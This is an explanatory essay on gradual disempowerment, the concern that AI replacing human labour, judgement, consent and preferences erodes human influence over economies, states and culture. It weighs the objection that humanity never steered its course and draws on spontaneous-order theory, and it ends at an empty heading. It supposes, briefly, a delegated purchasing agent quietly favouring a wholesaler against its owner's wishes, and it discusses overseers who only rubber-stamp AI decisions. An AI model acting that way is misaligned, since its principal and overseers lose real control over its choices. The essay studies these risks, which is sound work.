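# Disempowerment without a steerer: what humanity loses if AI replaces human labour, thought, consent and preferences

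## The warning about disempowerment and the objection that nobody was ever in control

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, states and culture through many small replacements of people by artificial intelligence (AI), with no seizure of power. A firm gives its purchasing to an AI system because the system is cheaper, and a ministry does the same with its casework. According to the warning, such decisions together push humanity aside, though nobody involved intends this. The idea takes its name from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. Earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI had mostly described either deliberate misuse or an abrupt takeover by AI systems, and the new argument depends on neither.

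The incoherence objection, raised by critics, is that the warning describes a loss that could not happen, because humanity has never controlled its own course and so has no control for AI to take away. Defenders of the warning can give several replies, one of which is the inputs reply. It holds that people produced and shaped even the outcomes nobody chose, through what they did, knew, accepted and wanted. If AI comes to supply those things instead, people lose something real, whether or not anyone was ever steering.

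### The warning in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment", which AI researchers normally use for machines, to societies as well. They call a system aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. They add that they are not arguing about whether such systems are just. Their argument has six steps.

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments respond to what people do, and in turn shape the future. At present they serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
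2. Two things keep them serving people. One is explicit action, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other is implicit: the systems rely on human labour and thought.
3. As the systems come to need people less, both of these weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
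5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate it in the others. Companies use money to influence policy, for example, and the policy then makes them more money.
6. If many systems drift at once, people would probably end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". That is the paper's definition of disempowerment, and at the far end of it people might be unable even to keep themselves alive.

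People use the explicit route when they vote, strike or boycott to change something. Kulveit and colleagues explain the implicit route with coffee. In a rich country a customer can reliably buy a cup, thanks to farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas who are mostly looking after their own interests. They serve her because she has money, whether or not they care about her. She has money mainly because she can do work that somebody will pay for. Implicit alignment is this tendency of a social system to serve people because it cannot function without them. By the paper's figures, consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP and pay for labour about 60%, and labour's share has been stable for over a century. If AI did the work, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and growers and shippers would have less reason to serve them.

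The argument depends mostly on this implicit route. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the societies that seized property, revoked rights and drove people to genocide still relied on human beings. That reliance left people with some influence, and it meant that the systems eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic needs. If AI replaced those people, even this minimal protection could disappear. They say people overlook implicit alignment because nobody has ever seen a large society run without human work and thought, but that is an equally good reason to be unsure how strong the effect is.

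According to the argument, people would let this happen mostly because of competition. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose ground to one that let AI systems make decisions faster, and a state that relied on human soldiers and officials would fall behind its rivals. Firms and states that gave in to this pressure would eventually displace those that resisted.

The paper separates two outcomes, relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth or even grow richer while their say in the economy shrinks, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a demanding test for calling relative disempowerment an existential catastrophe: people must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lose any realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on machines or a period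 of delegation is not enough. The incoherence objection also threatens the warning about relative disempowerment most. The harm is obvious without a theory of control when people cannot feed themselves, but if everyone is well fed, the complaint rests entirely on lost influence, and a defender of the warning has to say what that influence was.

### Farmers, fishing boats and Facebook

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, raises the objection by looking at the very long run. Nobody ten thousand years ago decided that settled farming would replace hunting and gathering. Nor did anyone decide that complex states would arise, slavery would become common, disease would increase, or social hierarchies and gender divisions would harden. He sees the transition to the modern world in much the same way. People did not meaningfully choose it, and he doubts that anyone really understood it.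 He thinks no generation gets to choose the future as long as strong competitive pressure or substantial random drift persists, though he allows for exceptions such as the early Christians, who had a fairly lasting influence. If this is generally true, it is unclear what people mean when they worry about losing control of the future.

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), which came out of research that Garfinkel supervised, explains how farming could spread without anyone choosing it. Land can feed more farmers than foragers, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when growing populations brought the two into conflict over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, so most people would probably have rejected farming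 if they had been given the choice. The writer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake humans ever made. Assadi answers that it was not really a mistake, since no one chose it.

Assadi offers this competitive story only as a plausible interpretation of the evidence and acknowledges counterexamples. Some political constitutions and many features of the world religions have lasted for centuries, though competition does not obviously favour them. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, probably at some cost to their economies. The claim that nobody chooses is therefore better supported over ten thousand years than over two hundred. Assadi suspects that competition has weakened only temporarily, because fast technological change has given it less time to act and incomes far above subsistence have reduced its pressure.

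Kulveit and colleagues expect people who keep humans in charge to lose out to people who do not, which is roughly how the foragers lost to the farmers. The parallel is awkward for them, because a critic may fairly ask why the spread of AI should count as humanity losing control if the spread of farming did not.

In the essay *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), Edward A. Lee, an engineer at Berkeley, raises the objection by considering how technology is designed. He first questions the word "we". If it means all 7.8 billion people then alive, he thinks it is absurd to suppose that they collectively control anything. He then asks what control would mean, and compares developing technology to steering a car while the map keeps changing, partly because of the driver's earlier turns.

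For most of his forty years of writing software, Lee believed that his programs were purely the result of his own decisions. He now calls that belief "digital creationism" and prefers an analogy from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote about the fishing boats of Brittany. Builders copy each boat from another boat. A very badly made one sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it, and in that sense the sea fashions the boats. Lee compares software engineers to the boat builders. They supply the variations, but the tools they inherit, the users and the surrounding culture have more influence on which variations survive. Teenagers may have done more than programmers to make Facebook what it is. Facebook also changes its users, who then change Facebook, and Lee describes this two-way process as technology coevolving with people. He doesn't think people are losing control, writing that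 "we can't lose what we don't have", because in his view they never had control in the first place.

Lee softens this strong conclusion almost at once by adding that people can nudge the process, just as gentle nudging can redirect a supertanker. A crew that can redirect a supertanker has a fair amount of control over where it goes. In the later chapter *Are We In Control?* (2024), Lee asks to what extent humans control the development of technology, which leaves room for partial control.

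Neither Lee nor Garfinkel offers the objection as a comfort. Lee, writing for Rorotoko about his book *The Coevolution* (2020), says that people who fear losing control of AI will not be reassured that they never really had any. Garfinkel thinks the results of AI could be much worse by present-day values than the results of farming were by the values of hunter-gatherers, but he treats that as a separate question from whether people will have less freedom to choose the results.

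The same thought appears outside discussions of AI. Tom Murphy, a physicist who writes about ecological limits, argues in *The Ride of Our Lives* that any tribe that declined fire or farming was outcompeted and disappeared. He compares human history to an amusement-park ride with an ornamental steering wheel. When Pew Research Center collected predictions about whether people will control important decisions in 2035, Peter Lunenfeld of UCLA answered that they will not, do not now, and rarely or never have.

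### The objection as an argument

Written out in premises, the objection runs as follows.

1. People can lose only what they had.
2. Disempowerment is the loss of control over humanity's course.
3. Control over humanity's course needs a steerer, that is, some person or body that sets a goal for that course and corrects towards it.
4. There has never been such a steerer.

These premises imply that AI cannot disempower humanity, because humanity never had what disempowerment is supposed to take away. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the warning has to reject a premise.

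Some writers reject the claim that nobody has ever steered. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues from nearly the opposite side to Garfinkel and Lee. He argues that they underestimate collective agency and depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He borrows an image from Alex Roland's book *War and Technology*, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. This is a useful correction where people can refuse a technology, but it applies less well to farming, because foragers who did not take it up tended to lose their land.

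Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, which reports Lee's argument as one of the positions in the current debate. They write that humanity has no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives, but that for most of history it has been "in the driver's seat" in setting and achieving its goals. Their clearest example is the ozone layer. People detected that it was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and carried out the ban, and the layer has gradually been recovering. This is a case of steering at the scale of the planet, but it concerns one well-defined problem and falls far short of setting humanity's course.

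Garfinkel himself lists other ways to restate the worry, which differ from the inputs reply. One is that humanity may miss a rare chance to take control for the first time.

Someone who gives the inputs reply accepts Garfinkel's history, in which nobody has ever steered humanity's course. But she denies that disempowerment means losing control of that course. She says that people would lose their part in producing what happens, and that they could have had this part without anyone steering.

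*Gradual Disempowerment* warns in its summary of a gradual loss of control of "our own civilization", the phrasing that Garfinkel and Lee object to. Its sixth claim, though, is about commanding resources and influencing outcomes, and influence does not obviously need a steerer. Douglas, one of the paper's two joint first authors, had already come close to accepting the critics' view of history. In *The Choice Transition* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas argue that forces nobody deliberately chose still mostly shape the world. They note that the present, with its nuclear weapons, social media and climate change, does not look much like what people in the 1870s hoped for their great-great-grandchildren. But they think humans have some ability to steer, and that it could grow. Douglas co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* two months later, so he saw no conflict between the two positions.

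Cotton-Barratt and Douglas count market forces, competition and cultural evolution among the unchosen forces. These are unsteered processes, like price formation or language change, in which no person or body sets the overall result as a goal and corrects towards it. The people inside such a process may still steer towards goals of their own. A shopkeeper aims at a profit and changes her prices when she misses it, and a speaker rephrases a sentence when her listener looks puzzled. A competitive process is not necessarily unsteered. Assadi separates competition that somebody set up for a purpose, as elections may be, from competition that grew out of uncoordinated actions and serves no coherent purpose.

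People can contribute a great deal to a result that none of them chose. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas give the example of factory farming, which many people find morally repugnant. They trace it to many individual preferences for eating meat, working through markets. According to the inputs reply, people supply unsteered processes with four things: labour, cognition (what they notice, know and judge), consent (their willingness to go along with rules and orders) and preferences. Even the cup of coffee takes all four, since somebody has to pick the beans, somebody has to know when they are ripe, enough people have to honour contracts and pay for the roads, and somebody has to want coffee.

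## The four human inputs and how they enter markets, states and culture

A human input is something that people supply to a social process and that affects its output. Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about AI replacing labour and cognition, while consent and preferences enter their account when people obey, vote or buy. Anyone who gives the inputs reply has to distinguish all four, because AI can replace one without replacing the others.

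Labour is effort that carries out a task somebody has already defined. Cognition is noticing, knowing and judging, wherever the result depends on them. Consent is going along with a rule or order that one could refuse. Preferences are what people want, to the extent that their wants affect the result.

One person can supply all four inputs in a day. A clerk in a benefits office supplies labour when she copies figures from paper forms into a computer, and any accurate typist would produce the same records. She also supplies cognition when a form leaves a question open, such as whether a man who sleeps at his sister's flat four nights a week lives there. Two competent clerks could disagree about that, and the man's income depends on which of them opens his file. If the minister orders the office to reject every claim from one district and the clerk complies, she supplies consent, because she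 could have refused or quietly lost the order. At lunchtime she supplies a preference by buying a cheese sandwich instead of ham, and the shop orders slightly more cheese.

Consent here means any compliance the process needs, even under threat, which usually voids consent in moral philosophy. A taxpayer who resents paying and a conscript who obeys out of fear both consent in this sense, so people can consent to things they do not want. Cognition is also distinct from preference. A shopper may want whichever coffee is best for her heart but be wrong about which one that is. An advertiser who changes her belief changes what she buys without changing what she wants.

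### From the grower to the customer

In the coffee example of Kulveit and colleagues, the chain starts with a grower, who chooses a variety and a slope to plant it on. She uses her own knowledge of the soil and the work of agricultural scientists who breed disease-resistant plants, so cognition enters before the harvest. The pickers supply labour and some cognition too, because the cherries ripen at different times and a picker has to tell by colour which ones to take. The grower also depends on consent. Her neighbours respect the boundary of her land, and her pickers follow the foreman's instructions. She in turn delivers at the price she agreed in spring, even if the market has risen since.

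Mill workers dry and sort the coffee beans, and drivers and dockers move them, which is mainly labour. Planners choose routes and customs officers check papers, which also takes judgement. A dock strike shows the role of consent, because the coffee stops moving even though the cranes and the ship are still there. Further along, a roaster tastes samples and decides how dark to roast the beans, and a barista pours the water and notices when it runs through too fast.

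The customer supplies the preference for coffee, backed by her money. If enough customers switched to tea, cafés would order fewer beans and some growers would eventually plant something else, without needing to know why. Workers' preferences also affect the price of coffee. If pickers would rather work in the city, growers have to pay them more to stay, and the price of a cup rises. A grower who replaces the pickers with a machine removes both their labour and the effect of their preferences about how to spend their days.

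A tax system uses the same four inputs. Clerks provide labour by processing returns, inspectors provide thought by judging whether a spare bedroom counts as an office, and most people consent by paying without being forced to. Voters' preferences about tax and spending influence the rates.

The labour in a language is trivial, since it consists of talking and writing. Cognition matters more, because listeners have to work out what a new word means before they can pass it on. Speakers consent to a convention whenever they use a word as others do, and slang spreads partly because they prefer some words to others.

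### Substitution, delegation and bypass

Substitution happens when a machine does a task that a person used to do. An optical sorter that rejects unripe coffee cherries replaces mill workers, but the cherries still get sorted. Delegation happens when a machine decides on a person's behalf. A café owner who tells an AI agent to keep her shop stocked still wants good coffee at a fair price, but the agent picks the supplier. Bypass happens when a process no longer needs the task at all. If a factory could make coffee from cultured cells, it would need neither people nor machines to pick cherries.

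Consent usually disappears because institutions find ways to act without it, rather than because machines consent in people's place. For example, many governments make employers deduct income tax from wages before workers receive the money, so collection depends less on each worker's willingness to pay and more on the employer's.

Bypass can also be a side effect of substitution. Suppose a ministry replaces a benefits clerk with software because it costs less than her salary. The minister then no longer has to wonder whether she will carry out an order about a particular district. Replacing her labour also removes the need for her consent, even though nobody intended that. This is probably the most important connection between the four inputs, because cutting labour costs can remove a person who was able to refuse.

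Delegation is harder to classify as a loss. The café owner can overrule or dismiss her agent, and a good agent may find her a better supplier than she would have found herself, which gives her preference more effect than before. But if she stops looking at the alternatives, she won't notice when the agent starts to favour one wholesaler for reasons unrelated to what she wants. Her preference then has less and less effect on the orders, even though she can still overrule the agent.

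The four inputs are separate, so AI can replace one while people still supply another. In a bakery where machines knead, bake, pack and plan the day's production, people supply no labour and hardly any cognition, and there are no bakers who could strike. But customers' preferences still shape the bakery's output, because it bakes more rye bread when they order more. In a warehouse, people may still walk the aisles and lift the boxes while following instructions from software about which box to take, by which route and how fast. The warehouse still uses their labour but no longer uses most of their cognition, and a count of jobs would not show the change.

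As the bakery example illustrates, automation alone doesn't show that people have lost influence over what an economy produces. A defender of the inputs reply has to say which input has been lost and why the remaining ones can't make up for it. For the bakery, the answer depends partly on whether customers still have an income to spend.

### Measuring displacement

Kulveit and colleagues propose separate measures for each domain. For the economy, they would track the fraction of corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision, as well as the labour share. For culture, they would compare how much widely consumed content comes from AI and how much from people. For politics, they suggest tracking the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security forces. They would also track the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of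 whether people can still understand it.

These proposals cover the inputs unevenly. The share of content that AI produces measures substitution, and unsupervised spending measures delegation. The role of AI in security forces comes closest to measuring consent, since a force that employs fewer people has fewer who could disobey. In May 2025, four months after the paper came out, Douglas still listed the basic questions as open: which features to use as indicators, how to combine them into a representative set, and how to act on them without encouraging people to game them. He called this the project he most wished he could do himself, but said he was making no effort to do it.

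Others from the same group have planned a Gradual Disempowerment Index. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and another of the paper's co-authors, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an August 2025 interview that Kulveit, Deger Turan and some others were trying to write questions concrete enough for experts and experienced forecasters to put probabilities on. He said that, at the time, anyone who disagreed with the warning had to write a paper or go on a podcast.

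Duvenaud acknowledged that this is hard. Someone has to define what it means for a group of people to want something and be unable to get it, and the obvious statistics are ambiguous. He had suggested rates of sexually transmitted disease as an indicator, but a steep fall might mean either that people had withdrawn into solitary virtual lives or that there had been a breakthrough in public health. He also doubted that the human share of national income would stay a reliable measure, because hybrids of people and AI might demand to count as human. If they succeeded, the figure could stay high while the money went to machines.

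The index does not seem to have appeared yet. Turan is affiliated with the forecasting platform Metaculus, which listed three indexes in July 2026, none by that name. The closest was an AI Diffusion Index of 21 questions about how quickly society will integrate AI by 2030.

A diffusion index would measure AI adoption, which is a poor guide to displacement. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who use AI to write all their code haven't necessarily lost power in any important sense, and many will be glad of the help. The post suggests adding interviews and testing whether human overseers merely rubber-stamp an AI's decisions. A tester would slip in cases the overseer should flag and count how many get through. One reader replied that this would miss institutional failures, such as when an overseer spots a problem but her employer does nothing for fear of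 liability. Still, unlike adoption figures, the test helps show whether a person who formally approves a decision is contributing any thought to it.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) treats a related problem mathematically, for one person who takes advice from an AI. A good measure of her power should reflect what she can steer, not her luck, and should not depend on assumptions about which goals people are likely to have. An existing measure, which Turner and colleagues published in 2021 under the name POWER, meets neither requirement. It averages the best results a person could reach from her present position under many possible goals, weighted by how likely each goal is. Someone who receives large rewards whatever she does therefore scores very high, even though she steers nothing. The automated bakery's customers would be in the same position if it sent everyone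 excellent bread regardless of their orders, since they would eat well without influencing the choice of loaf. Another measure, "empowerment", doesn't take goals into account at all, so a fall in it doesn't show how much the person can still achieve of what she wants.

The most developed proposal for groups comes from the research organisation RAND. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) starts from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing, and minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

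On a five-member board that votes by simple majority, for example, any three members are just enough to carry a motion, so there are ten possible winning trios. If AI systems take over the seats one at a time, the number of all-human trios falls from ten to four, then to one, then to none. Control of the board moves at the third replacement, when the three AI systems can carry a motion by themselves and the two remaining people no longer can.

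Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways for AI to reduce human agency. People may drop out of the deciding group, AI systems may join it, or an AI may choose which options reach the people who decide. In the third case, which they call agenda control, humans still cast every vote, but AI replaces the human thought that went into drawing up the choices. In the extreme case of their model, a single minimal coalition decides everything.

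Their approach suits boards, courts and parliaments, where somebody decides. It is much less useful for a price or a language, because nobody votes on those and there are no obvious coalitions to count. This is a serious gap for the inputs reply, which is mainly about outcomes that nobody decided.

RAND published the model in April 2026. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (June 2026), Boudreaux said he and his colleagues were still developing the "agency audits" that governments or companies could use to assess how each new AI model affects human decision-making. Until then, he recommended watching how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI handles one task or many.

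There is more evidence about individual users. *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (January 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to find out how often AI undermines people's own judgement about beliefs, values or actions. It concluded that the potential for this appears to be increasing. The accompanying paper, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), distinguishes this "situational disempowerment" from deference, so a user who follows an AI's advice does not count as disempowered for that reason alone. It also connects individual cases to the larger warning by suggesting that teams of people and AI might produce work that expresses different values from the work of people alone, and might still outcompete them by being faster or more capable. Important work would then drift away from human values even while people still took part in it.

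The 1.5 million conversations are a sample of how people use one product, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the world's work or decisions has moved to AI. Evidence from workplaces is rougher. An MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (October 2026). Machines in those companies seem to be taking over labour while people keep the judgement and the power to say no. Whether people do keep the judgement depends on how the new supervisors respond when the AI gets something wrong, which can't be determined from a count of job titles.

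## Order that nobody designed: from Ferguson and Smith to Hayek

The inputs reply assumes that people can shape a result without anyone planning it. Social theorists have argued for this since at least the eighteenth century, and they came to call the result spontaneous order, meaning a regular pattern that nobody designed and that arises from many separate actions. Their work helps the inputs reply answer the objection that people don't shape what nobody steers. It does much less to explain why it should matter that the separate actions come from people.

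### Neither natural nor designed

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) that nations "stumble upon establishments" that result from human action but not from human design. As *Ferguson and the Unintended Emergence of Social Order* explains, he thought institutions and forms of government come from what individuals do, not from the plans of theorists or great legislators. Ferguson says the first man who claimed a field and promised it to his heirs only wanted to keep it, and did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law. Ferguson was suspicious of founding heroes for the same reason. He thought Romulus and Lycurgus, the legendary founders of the Roman and Spartan constitutions, had probably been leaders among people who already favoured the same institutions.

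Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist who did most to develop the idea in the twentieth century, shortened Ferguson's phrase into the title of an essay, *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design* (1967). In it he criticises the division of everything into natural and artificial, which was inherited from the ancient Greeks. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, whose first volume came out in 1973, Hayek (1982) explains that "artificial" can mean either that people produced a thing by their actions or that they produced it by design. The price of wheat is artificial in the first sense but natural in the second, so one writer can call it artificial and another natural, and both can be right. Hayek puts such things in a third class, along with language, morals and money. He found an early version of this idea among sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuits. One of them, Luis Molina, wrote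 that the natural price of a thing depends on many circumstances, including people's whims and pleasures.

The incoherence objection is open to a similar confusion, because something can be unplanned and still be people's work. Garfinkel and Lee have good grounds for saying that nobody designed the spread of farming or the character of Facebook. But people brought both about, unlike an ice age, and Lee himself gives Facebook's teenage users much of the credit.

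Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, suggested why this is easy to miss. He observed in *The Logic of Liberty* that when people see a well-ordered arrangement, they instinctively assume that somebody put everything in its place (quoted in Literature of Liberty's *Invisible Hand Explanations of Society*, 1982). Hayek (1964), in *Kinds of Order in Society*, refers to the same book when he calls an order "polycentric", meaning that it results from many elements each responding to its own surroundings.

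The best-known image in this tradition is Adam Smith's invisible hand, which comes from a passage narrower than its reputation, about where merchants keep their money. In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith describes an Amsterdam merchant who ships corn from Königsberg to Lisbon, and wine and fruit back again, and never has his capital in sight. This makes him uneasy, so he brings some of the goods through Amsterdam even though he pays for extra loading and some duties. If profits are about equal, he would rather trade at home, where he knows the people he deals with and the law he would have to rely on. His money therefore employs more of his own countrymen, although he was thinking only of its safety and his gain. Smith claims only that such a merchant "frequently" does more for society than he would by trying to, and that it is not "always the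 worse" for society that he had no such aim. Smith used the phrase in three places, about early superstition, the distribution of income, and investment at home. The economist Jonathan Wight notes that on the surface the three uses have no connection.

### How barter could turn into money

Smith's merchant increases the total amount of business done at home. Carl Menger, the founder of the Austrian school of economics, tried to show that separate actions could also produce a whole institution, money. In *On the Origins of Money* (1892), he asks why people exchange useful goods for metal discs that they cannot eat or wear. Plato, Aristotle and the Roman jurists had answered that a law or a general agreement made the discs acceptable. Menger replies that such an important event would have had to happen in a great many places and people would have remembered it, but no reliable record of one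 exists. The lack of records isn't strong evidence about times before writing, but his own explanation does not depend on it.

He begins with a trade that fails under simple barter. A wants something B owns, B wants something C owns, and C wants something A owns. All three could get what they want, but no two of them can strike a bargain.

The problem is solvable because some goods are easier to sell than others. A dealer in corn can sell nearly any quantity on any market day and lose at most a few pence against the going price. Someone who has to sell astronomical instruments or Sanskrit manuscripts by the evening will take a heavy loss. Menger calls this property saleableness. It depends on how many people want the good, what they can pay, how easily a seller can divide it, and how well it travels and keeps.

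Suppose a woman comes to market with an astronomical instrument and wants a pair of boots. The bootmaker doesn't want the instrument, but a corn dealer offers her several sacks of corn for it. She already has plenty of corn at home, but she accepts because far more people, including the bootmaker, will take corn than will take her instrument. The trade brings her closer to getting the boots even if nobody else in the market has ever thought of trading this way. Menger's explanation depends on this, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to go first.

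Other traders see her go home in new boots, and some of them copy her. Each trader who accepts corn to pass it on makes corn a little easier to sell, which gives the next trader a better reason to accept it. In time everyone takes the most saleable goods without asking what they are for. Menger thinks precious metals became the most saleable because they are valuable for their bulk, easy to carry and slow to spoil. He concludes that money "has not been generated by law". He calls it "the unpremeditated resultant" of the efforts of individual members of society, in a passage that Dalziel quotes in *Money*.

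This story depends mainly on three of the four human inputs. People's preferences determine which goods are in wide demand. A trader uses her cognition to work out the detour, and her neighbours use theirs to notice that it succeeded. They also give a mild form of consent to the new practice when they accept something they have no use for. Nobody plans money, but if the traders had wanted different goods, or had been slower to learn from each other, they might have ended up with a different money or none.

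### How news about tin travels

Menger explains how an institution begins, while Hayek was more interested in what people contribute to a market every day once it exists. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argues against central planning, starting from the fact that nobody possesses all the knowledge an economy uses. He admits that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. Somebody knows that a machine is idle, or that a warehouse has spare stock. A shipper makes his living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty. Such facts cannot reach a planner as statistics, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and the planner's decision may depend on those differences.

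Hayek concludes that decisions have to stay with the "man on the spot", who knows his own circumstances better than a planner does. But he knows hardly anything about the rest of the economy, so he needs some way to find out what is happening elsewhere that matters to him.

Hayek's example is tin, which has become scarce because either a source of supply has failed or somebody has found a profitable new use for it. The few buyers who know about this compete for what is left, and the price rises. A woman who runs a cannery on another continent sees only that tin plate costs more than it did last month. She knows that her customers will accept plums in glass jars but expect sardines in tins, so she moves the plums to glass and keeps the tin for the sardines. Her order, with others like it, pushes up the price of glass, and people who use glass start to economise too. Hayek points out that the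 change spreads to tin's substitutes, then to their substitutes, and to everything made from any of them. Tens of thousands of people use less tin without an order from anyone, and most of them never learn why it became scarce. Hayek compares them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

The cannery owner learns something from the price and also influences it. She may be the only person who knows what her customers will put up with when they buy plums, and by acting on that knowledge she affects world demand for tin. She can do this without an overview of the tin market and without knowing that she is doing it. This is about as clear an example as the inputs reply could have of human thought shaping an unsteered process.

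The effect is also very small. One cannery hardly moves the price, and even all the users of tin together decide only how to use tin. Garfinkel could accept the whole example and still say that no generation chooses its future, and the inputs reply is not an objection to that claim.

### Invisible-hand explanations

The philosopher Robert Nozick called this kind of account an invisible-hand explanation. It takes a pattern that looks designed and shows how it could arise, or keep going, through the actions of agents who had no such pattern in mind. His examples included Menger's account of money and evolutionary explanations of animal traits, and he tried to show that a state could arise without anyone intending to found one. He thought two kinds of process were important. In the first, a filter removes whatever does not fit, as the sea removes badly built boats in the comparison that Lee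 borrowed from Alain. In the second, each part adjusts to its immediate surroundings, as the users of tin do, until the whole settles down.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (1997), in *The Invisible Hand and the Cunning of Reason*, distinguishes aggregative explanations from evolutionary ones. An aggregative explanation shows how a pattern arises from the combined actions of individuals. An evolutionary explanation shows why the pattern lasts, typically because it does something useful for the society that has it. She argues that conservatives have been able to use the invisible hand against social planners because they conflated the two kinds of explanation. Showing that nobody designed a custom does not establish whether it is useful.

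*Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (1987) divides the aggregative kind again, arguing that no single form of explanation can do everything Ullmann-Margalit asked of it. A genetic explanation traces how something came about, and a "systematic-dispositional" one describes what a certain kind of system tends to produce. Menger's story is more convincing as an account of what a barter market tends towards than as a history of money in any particular kingdom. The inputs reply holds either way, because even if a king created the first coins by decree, he was human and his subjects still had to accept them.

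### Engels and the parallelogram of forces

Most of these writers favoured free markets, but Friedrich Engels, a founder of Marxism, described something much like spontaneous order, which suggests that the idea is not simply an argument for leaving markets alone. Joseph Bloch had asked him whether he and Marx thought that production alone determined history. In his reply of 21 September 1890, included in *Marx-Engels Correspondence 1890*, Engels denies this and explains how he thinks historical events come about. Many individual wills collide, each person frustrates what the others want, and the result is "something which no one willed".

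Engels compares this to a parallelogram of forces, a construction from mechanics. Suppose two tugs are pulling a barge, one north with a force of three tonnes and the other east with a force of four. If we draw the two pulls as the sides of a rectangle, the diagonal gives their combined effect, a pull of five tonnes (since 3² + 4² = 5²) about 53 degrees east of north. Neither captain was trying to go that way, but both affected where the barge went. Engels says the same about history. People don't get what they want, but it doesn't follow that their wills "equal zero", because "every will contributes to the resultant". The English translators of Menger and Engels both chose the word "resultant".

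A defender of the inputs reply can use this picture to separate two possible effects of AI. If a machine takes over the second tug and pulls east with the same four tonnes, the barge keeps its course, but the tug's captain no longer has any part in it. If the machine pulls with six tonnes, it replaces the captain and also turns the barge further east.

Engels was less hopeful about people's influence. He adds that people's circumstances, above all economic ones, make them want what they do, and that the economic movement finally prevails by necessity through all the accidents. On that view, people's efforts affect the details of what happens more than the eventual outcome. The defender can accept his account of how forces combine without accepting that necessity, but she then needs separate evidence that people's efforts affect more than the details.

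### Iron filings and AI buyers

The orders described so far have all been made up of people, but Hayek's definition is much wider. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* he counts things of any kind as forming an order if somebody who knows one part of the arrangement can predict the rest fairly well. He calls an order that someone makes a taxis and an order that forms itself a cosmos. A general makes a taxis when he draws up his troops for battle. Hayek's first examples of a cosmos are physical. A chemist can't build a crystal by placing the atoms one at a time, but she can create the conditions in which they arrange themselves. When a teacher scatters iron filings on a sheet of paper above a magnet, anyone can predict the general shape of the curves, though not where a given filing will end up.

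Hayek says that such an order forms because its elements follow rules in responding to their surroundings. The elements don't have to know the rules, just as iron filings don't. Some rules produce no order. For example, gas molecules that all move steadily in straight lines end up in what physicists call perfect disorder, and people who tried to kill everyone they met would not form a society. In a market, the main regularity in people's behaviour is that they usually prefer a larger return for their effort to a smaller one.

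An AI agent can follow that rule at least as reliably as a person. Suppose AI systems do the purchasing for every cannery, glassworks and mine. A mine closes and the price of tin rises. The cannery's agent has the sales records for plums and sardines, so it orders jars for the plums, and the agent at the glassworks raises its price. Everything in Hayek's example still happens, including that hardly any of the buyers know why the price of tin rose. By his definition this is a spontaneous order. His argument against central planning shows that decisions belong with whoever has the local knowledge, which in this market is the agent rather than the cannery owner.

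Hayek also remarks that an abstract order can persist while all its elements change, as long as the relations between them stay the same. He meant this as a strength, but it is a difficulty for the inputs reply, because firms could replace every human trader in a market one at a time, and an economist who watched only the prices might not notice the change.

The agents' goals could still come from people. In 1945 Hayek wrote of using resources for ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know", and an agent that buys tin for a cannery ultimately serves someone who wants sardines. But the definition of spontaneous order does not require this. Agents that traded with one another for their own ends would also form a spontaneous order if they followed suitable rules.

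A defender can find more help in Hayek's account of unstated rules. People follow many rules of morals and custom without being able to state them, much as children speak grammatically before they have heard of grammar. Suppose a coffee roaster never drops a grower after one bad harvest, but has never thought of this as a policy. If her firm hands the buying to an AI agent and tells it to keep costs down, the rule disappears along with her, though nobody decided to abolish it. It is hard to say how often this would happen. Hayek thought that people learn such rules by example and imitation, and an AI system that learned from years of the roaster's orders might learn this one too.

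### Surviving rules and good rules

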